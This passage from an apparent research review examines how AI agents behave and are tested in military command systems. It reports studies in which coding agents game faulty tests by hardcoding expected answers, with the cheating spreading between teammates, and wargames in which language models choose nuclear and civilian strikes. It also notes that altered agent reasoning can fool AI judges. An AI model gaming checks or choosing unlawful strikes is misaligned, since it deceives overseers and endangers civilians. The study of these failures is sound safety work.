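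An error can also come to look more certain as agents pass it on. Suppose one agent describes a blurred image as a "possible launcher". A second agent shortens this to "launcher reported", a third counts the description and the summary as two sources, and a fourth lists the site as confirmed. No single step is a large mistake. According to Richard and colleagues, whether such an error grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself. In a chain, each agent sees only the previous summary, but an agent that can open the original report might notice the word "possible".

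The way agents are connected also affects their ordinary performance. Richard and colleagues cite findings that the choice of framework for linking agents matters about as much as the choice of model. But they also cite an analysis in which seven of ten recent coordination methods had effects smaller than the normal variation between runs. Some of the reported advantages of particular arrangements may therefore be due to chance.

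The last problem is that several outputs can each be valid but contradict one another. Richard and colleagues illustrate this with their planning system, in which a coordinating agent merges supply, strike and surveillance plans from three subagents. Each plan is sound, but the three may be based on different force positions and timetables. Suppose a brigade has to destroy a missile battery.

| Plan | Position of the brigade's launchers | Timing |
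|---|---|---|
| Supply | At their base, where trucks can deliver fuel and ammunition | Until Thursday |
| Strike | 40 km further forward, with the battery in range | From Wednesday |
| Surveillance | Forward, after a move on Thursday | Drones start looking for the battery on Thursday |

The merged plan sends the launchers forward on Wednesday without fresh supplies, to fire at a battery that no drone has yet located. A logistics officer who checked only the supply plan would find nothing wrong with it, nor would specialists in the other two fields find errors if they checked only their own plans.

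Human staffs also produce plans like this. But Richard and colleagues argue that staff officers used to check one another's assumptions by talking while they planned, and that the coordinating agent has now replaced those conversations. Giving all three subagents the same table of positions and times before they start would prevent this contradiction, but not one about something missing from the table, such as which bridges can carry a launcher. Other researchers have proposed separate agents that check each handover. These could catch a garbled or impossible figure, but probably not a well-formed plan that is wrong.

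Richard and colleagues inferred these problems from how agentic systems work and from research outside the military, and did not test for them in a command system. They also point out that flexible joint problem-solving, another emergent behaviour, is one of the main reasons for using several agents.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The best experimental evidence on teams of agents comes from programming. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments and fixed the design and predictions of each in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

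Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, in which one of the expected answers was wrong, so every correct program failed. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it broke either prohibition to pass the faulty test, typically by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer. In most of the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' programs, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected" by an automatic check.

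The table shows results for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model that Vaid used most. The results come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| An empty record, and a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
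| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, or they may copy the method in the record because it passes the test. The results suggest that both matter. Reversing the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68% in the same experiment, so the label had an effect. But most agents still copied a method that an audit had condemned.

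Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early. A warning in the team chat cut cheating to 20% when the cheat had no label, but 82% of agents cheated despite the same warning when the record already showed the cheat as accepted. Cheating also carried over to new problems within a conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. The gap shrank to 39% against 32% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

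Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread was not permanent.

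The effect of one accepted cheat varied widely by model. It raised cheating from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This difference may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied such cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

The same conditions could exist in a command system. Suppose an agent must cite two independent sources to propose a target, and software checks this by counting citations. One agent cites the same radio intercept under two report numbers, and the proposal passes. Every agent that reads the list of accepted proposals now has an example of how to pass the check with a single source.

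How likely this is depends on conditions that Vaid did not test. All the tasks were programming problems that nobody could pass honestly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. A headquarters has fewer pass-or-fail checks, and its officers may notice a duplicated source. The percentages therefore don't transfer, but the risk of judging a team by tests of its members probably does, because an agent that cheated 7% of the time alone did so almost every time once it had seen a cheat succeed. Vaid's main remedy, accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, would be harder to apply to a military plan, which often can be tested only by carrying out the operation.

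### Drones in a swarm

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate mainly by reacting to their neighbours, without a central controller steering each one. Williams and Scharre write in *Autonomous Systems*, a volume they edited for NATO, that swarms appeal to armed forces because one person can direct many vehicles by giving them a mission, whereas today's remote control takes one person per vehicle.

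The basic method for controlling drone swarms comes from computer animation. In 1987 Craig Reynolds showed that simulated birds would flock if each followed three rules: it kept a minimum distance from its neighbours, matched their direction and speed, and stayed close to them. If a drone at the front turns to avoid a building, its neighbours match the turn, and then their neighbours do the same. The swarm can divide around the building and rejoin on the far side, though none of the rules covers buildings or the shape of the swarm. If a drone crashes, its neighbours close the gap.

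The rule for matching direction shows both the strength and the weakness of this method. For example, ten drones in a ring might all be heading north, with each repeatedly setting its heading to the average of its own and its two neighbours'. If a gust turns one drone 30 degrees east, that drone and its two neighbours are each 10 degrees off after one step. The error keeps spreading and shrinking until all ten are 3 degrees off, which hardly matters.

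Now suppose the drone has a faulty compass and stays at 30 degrees whatever its neighbours do. The others keep averaging towards its heading and nothing corrects them, so all ten end up 30 degrees off course. The averaging rule absorbs a brief disturbance, but it lets a persistent fault in one drone misdirect the whole swarm. An enemy who can feed false data to a single drone might exploit this. Designers can make drones ignore a neighbour that differs too much from the rest, but the swarm will then respond more slowly when only one drone has detected a real obstacle.

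Field trials have shown that drone swarms work outside simulation. In October 2016, three US Navy fighters released 103 small Perdix drones over California, and the Pentagon reported that the drones made collective decisions, flew in adaptive formations and repaired gaps in the group. In DARPA's last OFFSET exercise, in 2021, the contractor Raytheon BBN had one operator direct 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones in a mock town. These fairly old demonstrations show that coordination on this scale is possible, but they provide little evidence of how often a swarm does something harmful that nobody intended. Measuring that would take many flights, some of them against an opponent trying to mislead the drones.

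### Opposing systems and runaway interaction

Designers can at least fly a swarm again with different rules. They cannot rehearse with the enemy's software. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that this makes autonomous weapons dangerous to the forces that use them, even if each weapon normally works well. The argument draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" and has four main premises:

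1. In complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, small failures sometimes combine in ways that nobody foresaw.
2. Opponents hide their systems from each other and look for weaknesses to exploit, so neither side can test how the systems will interact.
3. Autonomous systems can do a great deal of damage before a person understands what is happening and steps in.
4. War has no referee who can stop both sides.

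Scharre concludes that militaries should, where possible, require a person to approve each engagement. The pause for approval gives people time to notice that something is wrong.

Two automated systems can escalate a clash even if only one of them is aggressive. Suppose side A's software answers every action with one 1.2 times as forceful, and side B's with one 0.9 times as forceful. A full exchange multiplies the force by 1.2 × 0.9, or 1.08, so the force doubles after about nine exchanges, although B always answers with less than it received. If A's factor were 1.1, the product would be 0.99 and the clash would slowly die down. Neither side can calculate the product, because each knows only its own factor. The speed of the exchanges determines how long people have to stop the clash, though not whether it grows in this example. At one exchange a second, the force doubles in about nine seconds,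 compared with about nine hours at one an hour.

Scharre's main precedent is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% within minutes. According to the first official report, an automated program sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours to sell, and high-frequency trading programs reacted to it and to one another. Exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast. On one day in August 2015, they tripped more than 1,000 times.

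The 2010 flash crash is a weaker precedent for military agents than it looks. Its cause is still disputed, and US prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market, so the crash may have been partly an attack. Trading programs can also repeat an action thousands of times at almost no cost, whereas missiles run out and aircraft have to refuel. The comparison fits cyber operations much better, and Williams and Scharre's volume identifies cyberspace as the place where a race for faster reactions would be most destabilising.

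The first premise also does not specify how often accidents happen. Scharre calls them inevitable over a long enough period, but acknowledges that nuclear power and space travel have become safer. A commander needs to know whether to expect such an accident once a week or once a century, and normal-accident theory does not provide a rate. The digital-rights organisation EFF (2018) goes further and calls the interactions between deployed military systems "impossible to model". That seems too strong, because the A3 researchers modelled interactions among many aircraft, and the obstacle in war is mostly that the enemy's rules are secret. A force can still test its system against a range of imagined opponents, though it may not imagine the right one.

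Requiring human approval for each shot can also make a defence too slow to stop incoming missiles or rockets. By 2015, at least 30 countries had, or were developing, defences that can fire at them without such approval. Scharre accepts this for the close defence of ships, vehicles and bases under human supervision. But once both sides have such defences, the pressure to shorten decisions may extend to other uses of force. A force that pauses while its opponent does not may lose, so a voluntary limit is hard to keep. Williams and Scharre's volume suggests making forces resilient enough to withstand a sudden attack, as nuclear powers did with weapons that could survive a first strike. Leaders could then wait to find out what had happened.

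The argument applies only in part to decision-support systems such as Maven and Agent Network, because an officer has to approve each strike, which adds a pause to every exchange. Two such systems could still lead their users to escalate if each recommended a somewhat stronger response and the officers usually agreed.

### Wargames between language models

Researchers have begun to test this by having language models play opposing states. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, summarises two studies from 2024, both on models now long out of date. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to the scenario's wording. Payne objects that such studies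 mostly used single decisions or simple scoring, which exclude reputation and learning.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) examined how GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 chose targets when acting for states in 90 multi-turn simulated crises set in three regions. All three models chose civilian targets in breach of international humanitarian law, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 selected an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5.

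Drinkall also scored the harm to civilians that the models' choices implied. The average score rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. Opposing agents escalating in response to each other could explain this rise, but so could the scenario growing more desperate or a model's accumulated text growing longer. To separate these causes, a researcher could run the same model against an opponent with a fixed script and see whether the score still rose. Drinkall tested ordinary commercial models and does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave.

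Payne's own experiment focused more on how the models interacted. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. In every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described in words, without numbers. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's action with a more violent one and told only that player that it was an accident.

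| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering. The mildest action they took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

The percentages for all-out war come from only three cases. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times after choosing an extreme but lesser action that the accident rule then raised to the maximum. Neither the choice nor the accident alone would have led to all-out war. Real crises also involve accidents, and a player that habitually stops just short of catastrophe leaves no margin for them.

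Some outcomes depended on which models played each other. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained for most of the game, and Gemini came to expect that to continue. On what became the last turn, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear one. An evaluator who watched only GPT-5.2's first 18 turns would have made the same mistake. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one.

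There are good reasons not to read these figures as forecasts. They come from only 21 games, and the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of deadlines from those of scenarios. The models played heads of state with free choice of weapons, a role that no military has announced for them. Payne calls the rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but people playing the same game would have been a better comparison than real leaders, who face real consequences. The unused concessions are harder to attribute to the study's design, because they were available on every turn to all three models, including those that were losing badly.

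### Interactions in real operations

The evidence from wargames and Vaid's networks is all experimental. The clearest cases from military service involve older, rule-based software and one side's own equipment. Scharre recounts that American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

On 24 March, a battery's software mistook a British Tornado for a missile that homes in on radars. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft also failed, and the operator approved the shot, which killed two people. Commanders then kept the batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April, a battery displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference, perhaps from nearby radars. The operator switched the battery from standby to ready, apparently without realising that it was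 set to fire automatically. The battery fired at once and hit an American F/A-18, killing the pilot. Investigators never established why the missile headed for that aircraft.

The second accident comes close to emergent behaviour. The standby order was a sensible response to the first shooting, and going to ready was a sensible response to a missile warning, but with the automatic setting, the two together had the same effect as an order to fire. The equipment also malfunctioned, so the combination of sensible decisions was not the only cause. Scharre argues that people at least kept the failures from multiplying, because they could halt the batteries once they saw something was wrong.

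The Patriots fired in only 11 engagements during the invasion, so the two accidents made up 18% of them. The accidents were very rare relative to the roughly 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. These figures show why a low failure rate per encounter is not reassuring when a system has millions of encounters.

A day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired at the battery and destroyed its radar, but nobody was killed. The battery and the pilot had each treated a friendly force as a threat, and neither had software that could identify the other as friendly in time.

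## Predictability and what testing can show

Predictability is how well an informed person can say in advance what a system will do in a given situation, so it depends on what the person knows as well as on how the system works. When an operator switched a Patriot battery to ready on 2 April 2003, it fired at once, apparently to the operator's surprise. An engineer who knew about the automatic setting would have expected it to fire.

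People easily confuse predictability with reliability, which is how often a system succeeds, and with understandability, which is whether a person can follow its reasons. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes predictability as AI doing what we expect, and understandability as AI doing so for reasons we can understand.

### One quality without the others

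*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compares six imaginary self-driving systems. All have the same expected score, 62.5%, but their failures are spread differently over winding and foggy roads, which makes some much easier to predict than others.

The same can happen with software that recognises vehicles in drone images. Suppose two programs each get 625 of 1,000 images right. The first program's errors all occur in fog, while the second's are scattered at random. The two are equally reliable, but an operator can switch the first off in fog and trust it the rest of the time, whereas every answer from the second needs checking. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) distinguishes reliability from predictability because a failure can itself be predictable.

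Neither program has to be understandable. Operators could learn from experience that the first one fails in fog even if nobody knows how its neural network tells a tank from a lorry. Conversely, a reliable and understandable system can still surprise everyone. The British flight-planning software normally worked, and engineers could eventually explain every step of its failure in August 2023, but nobody had foreseen it.

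Some unpredictability comes from ignorance and some from chance. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) calls these "epistemic" and "aleatory". More knowledge would have helped the Patriot operator, but it does not help anyone predict a single roll of a die. It is easy, though, to predict roughly how many sixes will come up in 6,000 rolls. A language-model agent is unpredictable in both ways. Testers may be able to estimate how often it will choose a certain kind of plan, but a commander has to deal with the one plan it produces on a given occasion.

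The same study measures how predictable a system feels to its users, which may differ from how predictable it is. The researchers asked 20 online workers what "understanding an AI system" meant to them, and most mentioned predictability without prompting. People evidently connect the two ideas, but *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists unpredictability and a lack of explanations as separate problems. Unpredictability means that testers have to try a wide range of conditions, while a lack of explanations makes it harder to find out why a system failed.

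### From a test to a claim about use

Testers want to predict from a trial how a system will behave in service. The usual way to set out that inference is an assurance case, which Richard and colleagues divide into claims about the system, evidence for those claims and an argument connecting the two.

For a tool that recommends supply routes for heavy lorries, the claim might be that it proposes an impassable road less than once in 1,000 routes. The evidence is that it proposed none in 3,000 simulated cases. The argument is that the simulated roads resemble the real ones, that the army will use the same version of the software, and that the testers would have noticed a bad route. If the enemy then destroys several bridges and the tool's map is out of date, the evidence is still true, but it no longer supports the claim because the simulated roads no longer resemble the real ones.

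Richard and colleagues consider the argument connecting test results to claims the weak point for agentic systems. A programme can satisfy the required process by publishing precise claims and many test results, without anyone having examined whether those results apply to the system in use. This matters for Agent Network because a promise of rigorous testing doesn't establish what the tests will be able to prove.

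The US military usually measures a technology's maturity by its readiness level, which runs from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the system has worked successfully in operations. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that an AI model can reach level 7, a prototype demonstrated in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Mechanical systems usually fail in repeatable ways, so a few demonstrations reveal more about them than about AI models.

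Browne and Bailey propose that commanders look for "justified confidence" instead, based on tests in varied and hostile conditions and with the people who will use the system. The confidence needed depends on the job. A 5% error rate might be acceptable in a tool that only makes recommendations but not in one that controls a weapon. They expect that some systems will need thousands of simulated sorties, which takes time and money.

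### Eight assumptions behind military testing

To find out where the argument fails, Richard and colleagues reviewed how armed forces test AI and autonomous systems. They screened 26 documents, mostly from US, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice if the document described it in enough detail to identify what testers examine, at what stage and against what criterion. The practices covered eight subjects, including performance, robustness, security and teamwork with people, at three stages: component testing, whole-system testing and monitoring after deployment. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists in July and August 2026.

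For each practice, they asked what it assumes about the system under test. They kept an assumption only if a description stated or clearly implied it. This left eight assumptions, which fall into four groups.

| Group | What testers assume | How an agentic system can upset it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Behaviour falls into classes, so one case can stand for many | The agent puts together new actions as it works |
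| Specifiability | Testers know what kinds of input the system will receive | The agent decides what to look up |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and databases stay the same | People add tools or subagents after certification |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory carries over |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Stored memories alter behaviour without any declared change |
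| Stability | The goal stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Agents exchange free text that nobody specified |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and can stop it in time | The agent works faster and less transparently than the operator can follow |

Specifiability concerns whether testers can describe the system's behaviour well enough beforehand to choose a fair sample of it. They normally sort cases into classes and test one or two from each. Richard and colleagues imagine a system that proposes new tasks for units across a theatre. One proposal moves a maintenance unit from one support area to another. Another moves the unit that screens the main force an hour before that force attacks, leaving the main force exposed when it is most vulnerable. Both are "unit reassignments", so a tester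 might put them in the same class, test only the first and pass the second without seeing it. Finer classes would help here, but the danger comes from the combination of unit, time and plan, and nobody can list all such combinations in advance.

Stability concerns whether earlier test results still apply. In another of their examples, a system maintains the picture of ships and aircraft around a naval task group as officers come and go on watch. It passes on its own inferences along with sensor observations, without marking which is which. If it concludes at two in the morning that a faint contact is probably a fishing boat, the officer who takes over at six sees the contact shown as a fishing boat, without the "probably". The stored conclusion also affects what the system does next, perhaps by making it less likely to send a drone for another look. The software version is the same one that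 passed its tests, so no rule requires a new test. Wiping the memory at each change of watch would restore the tested system, but it would also erase the picture that the system is meant to preserve between watches.

Composability fails in the four ways described earlier for teams of agents, and supervisability depends on the operator as much as on the software.

The review by Richard and colleagues is limited by its sources. They used public documents, so secret programmes may already deal with some of these problems, and they chose interviewees through personal contacts. Like their account of teams of agents, the review relies on reasoning rather than trials, so it gives good reasons to doubt a particular inference but no estimate of how often that inference is wrong.

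### The arithmetic of a clean record

Even if every assumption held, a clean test record would only put a probable upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose testers run a system 3,000 times and see no failures. If the true failure rate were one in 1,000, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the testers can be about 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. They cannot claim a much lower rate with the same confidence, because a system that fails on average once in 2,000 runs would produce the same clean record about 22% of the time.

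If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below 3/*n* with about 95% confidence. Supporting a rate of one in a million therefore takes three million trials without a failure. If all of the 180 flights that SMART had helped reroute by November 2026 went well, that would show only that fewer than about one such change in 60 goes badly. It would also leave out the recommendations that managers turned down. Even a low failure rate can mean frequent failures in service. A tool that makes 200 recommendations a day and fails once in 1,000 will fail about every five days.

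The rule requires independent trials. If the 3,000 runs consist of 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and failure depends mainly on the scenario, the testers have closer to 30 independent trials. The limit then rises from one in 1,000 to about one in ten. If the agent has memory, earlier trials also influence later ones. Testers can clear the memory before each run, but they are then testing an agent without the memory it will have in service.

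Small error rates compound over long tasks. If an agent takes 50 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 50 succeed is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. To finish 99% of tasks without an error, it would need to get each step right about 99.98% of the time.

But the steps of an agent are rarely independent, because each one uses the results of earlier ones. If a task has 50 steps and each fails in 1% of runs, the share of runs without any error could be anywhere from 50% to 99%. It is 99% if all the errors fall in the same few runs, for instance because the agent misread its orders at the start, and 50% if no run contains more than one error. Tests of single steps cannot show where in this range an agent falls, so testers have to run whole tasks. They also have to decide what counts as failure, since an agent may correct a wrong step.

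The kind of staged simulation used for free flight can estimate much lower rates with fewer runs. However, it needs a model that includes everything affecting what happens next, and such a model would be very hard to build for language-model agents in a headquarters.

### Claims that tests can still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record does not support a broad claim such as "this system is safe for battle management". They think narrower claims are still possible if the methods behind them mature.

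One claim is that a system is fit for a stated role under stated conditions. Developers of self-driving cars already declare the roads, weather and speeds a vehicle is designed for, then test it in a sample of conditions within those limits. For a planning tool, the stated role and conditions might be drafting supply plans for one brigade, in a region with up-to-date maps, for an officer to check. This is the easiest of the claims to understand, but an enemy, unlike weather or roads, has a strong incentive to push the tool outside its stated conditions.

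Testers could also claim to be able to recognise an unsafe or invalid course of action even when the final answer looks right. An agent might locate a missile battery correctly after opening a file that it had no authority to read, and a test that scored only the location would miss this. Checking every step by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models as judges. Richard and colleagues report that, in the first benchmark of such judges with expert annotations, none performed well on every type of task. Another study found that changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, could raise the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. The researchers therefore consider AI judges more suitable for finding cases that deserve attention than for certifying a system.

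For a few serious actions, software can check a rule just before the agent acts and block anything that breaks it. For example, a program can enforce the rule "Do not move the screening unit in the six hours before an attack without the commander's approval." The rule "Do not leave the main force exposed" is much closer to what the commander wants, but no program could check for every form of exposure. Where such a check is possible, a claim that relies on it is probably the strongest of the four kinds, because it does not depend on predicting what the agent will try to do.

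The last claim is about how much a system's behaviour varies. Testers run the same task many times, with the same software, tools and starting memory, and report the spread of plans and completion times. A wide spread would explain why two headquarters with the same information received different plans even though neither had made a mistake. The measured spread also provides the baseline needed to tell whether an agent's behaviour has changed in service.

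Much of the evidence would then have to come from use. One proposal is to keep a frozen copy of the certified system, feed it a sample of the live inputs and compare its behaviour with that of the system in service. Richard and colleagues also want test evidence to have an expiry date, and the remaining uncertainty to have a named owner, so that the decision to field a system is reviewed at intervals. However, nobody has established how large a change should trigger a new test. If the threshold is too low, normal variation will repeatedly take the system out of service, and if it is too high, the system can drift a long way before anyone acts. Many of the methods come from recent preprints, and researchers have not validated them in command and control.

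### An examination for air traffic agents

Air traffic control has the advantage of an existing, regulated way to decide whether a newcomer is competent. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted it for software as part of Project Bluebird. New controllers at NATS take a five-month basic course with about 30 practice exercises in a simulator, set in a fictional sector called Medway. The researchers rebuilt the exercises in their own simulator. Agents could practise on them freely, but the examination exercises stayed hidden, as they do for human trainees.

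An agent controls traffic in three half-hour runs while an instructor watches. The instructor grades each area of competence as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved, and writes a report justifying the grades. A certified assessor then reads all the reports and marks each area satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The agent must get a satisfactory mark in every area to pass. There is no fixed pass mark, and a small isolated error will probably not fail an agent, but a pattern of errors may.

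The examination covers four of the six areas taught on the course: safety, controlling, planning and coordination. Controlling means giving effective instructions, and coordination means delivering each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed point and level. The researchers left out radio communication and human factors, such as resilience after a mistake.

Two prototype agents took the examination in January 2025. Hawk follows a decision tree based on training materials, instructors' comments and interviews with experts. Falcon is an optimiser that adjusts each aircraft's planned route and levels until it finds an efficient solution that meets its constraints. Hawk retook the examination in August 2025, after its developers revised its rules.

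| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

Neither agent passed, although Hawk improved a good deal. The assessor noted three cases of aircraft missing their exit levels under Hawk's control in January and none in August. Hawk had also begun to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. The developers had worked from the first round of comments, so some of the improvement may be limited to the faults those comments described.

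Both agents failed on safety, although the assessors recorded no loss of separation by either. With Falcon, they found several situations in which safety "was not ensured"; with Hawk, they counted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation.

Two instructions can both keep aircraft apart in a simulator but differ in what would happen if something went slightly wrong. Suppose one aircraft is flying level at 33,000 feet, and another must climb across its path from 30,000 to 36,000 feet. An agent calculates that the second aircraft will be well above the first before their paths cross, and clears it for the whole climb. In the simulator, the aircraft climbs as calculated and the two stay far apart. A careful controller would clear it only to 32,000 feet until the paths have crossed. If the pilot responds late or the aircraft climbs slowly, the agent's instruction can bring the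 two together, while the controller's keeps them at least 1,000 feet apart without further instructions.

Controllers learn from the start of their training to give instructions that are safe in this sense. Examining agents by the same standard is also sensible, because three runs are far too few to measure how often an agent fails. An agent that lost separation in 60% of runs would still complete three independent runs without a loss about 6% of the time. The instructors can learn more from watching how the agent keeps aircraft apart, since an instruction that leaves no margin suggests that the agent could lose separation in runs that nobody has simulated.

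This makes the result depend on the instructors' judgment, so Carvell and colleagues tested how well instructors agree. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 half-hour recordings, some of human trainees and some of agents. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement. This is far better than chance but leaves room for dispute over individual grades. The instructors graded agents about as consistently as people. Carvell and colleagues also compared the simulator with records from the training college. In each of the three exercises, at least 92% of aircraft stayed within 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet of their recorded paths on average.

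A controller who shares a sector with an agent, or has to take over from it, needs to know what it will do next. Unfamiliar solutions make the agent harder to predict even when they are safe, which is a reason to judge it by how people work. A fair objection is that an optimiser might find safe solutions that instructors don't recognise, and Carvell and colleagues say that Falcon's efficient routes were less like the taught techniques than Hawk's. The bigger limitation is that the examination covers only the basic course, the first stage of a controller's training, so even an agent that passed would be a long way from handling live traffic.

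### Testing language models on the law of war

Military planning has no equivalent of this examination, but researchers have started to test whether language models respect the law of armed conflict. One of its central rules is distinction, which requires forces to direct attacks only at military objectives. Drinkall's legal-risk benchmark, published in 2025, used 90 crisis simulations in which the same model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each country could take up to three actions a turn from a list of 30, which included five strikes on military targets, five on civilian ones and five on "dual-use" sites such as bridges and power stations.

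Each of the three models went through 30 simulations. The last column below, calculated from the second, gives the share of simulations that would have contained at least one civilian strike if such strikes had occurred independently at the average rate.

| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation (95% confidence interval) | Simulations with at least one | Expected if strikes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
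| LLaMA 3.1 | 3.47 (2.03–4.91) | About two-thirds | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 (0.41–2.59) | About one-third | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 (0.11–1.69) | About one-sixth | 59% |

The strikes were heavily clustered. Two of the models made many in some simulations and none in most of the others. A tester who ran Gemini 2.5 three times would probably have seen no civilian strikes. The averages also don't show how low the rate per action was. Each simulation had up to 252 actions, and LLaMA 3.1 struck civilian targets in roughly 1.4% of them, yet two-thirds of its simulations included at least one such strike.

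The difference in the average number of strikes was statistically significant only between LLaMA 3.1 and Gemini 2.5. All three models chose dual-use targets about equally often, between 15 and 17 times per simulation. Strikes on these targets can be lawful, depending on the target's military value and the expected harm to civilians. Drinkall acknowledges that half the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and that the study did not compare the models with people.

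Models seem to have more difficulty following the law than knowing it. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US military rules on the law of war, the use of force and professional ethics. One question concerns an attack likely to kill 15 civilians, and the right answer is that it may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage and the force takes feasible precautions. GPT-4o averaged 95.4%, level with the best score, but it chose a civilian target at least once in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. In an assurance case, the examination score would therefore be weak evidence of lawful targeting.

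Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Drinkall's benchmark on newer models. The closest substitute is *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models in January and February 2026 on 136 scenarios adapted from real conflicts since 1945. It measured how often a model's recommendation stayed within the legal limits that applied.

Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 92.0% of cases, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.0%. Three small models that can run on a laptop without a network connection complied in only 31% to 38.5%. When the researchers compressed these models further to save memory, compliance fell to between 7.5% and 14.5%. This matters for survivability because a unit that has lost contact with headquarters may have only a small model.

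The models that most often broke the law were also the worst at mentioning the legal limits that applied, so Li and colleagues think most breaches came from failing to notice a limit. This fits the contrast with the multiple-choice test, where the question points to the relevant rule. A model's refusal rate was a poor guide to its compliance. Claude Opus 4.6 complied more often than GPT-5.4 Pro, although it refused only 8.1% of scenarios and GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4%.

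The scores warrant some caution because the three language models that did the marking, using checklists written by military lawyers, were among the nine under test. The scores also can't show whether newer models would do better than older ones in Drinkall's simulations, which used different scenarios and scoring. Recent language models recognise tests more often than earlier ones did, so good behaviour in a simulation is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

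## Human oversight: when approval counts as a decision

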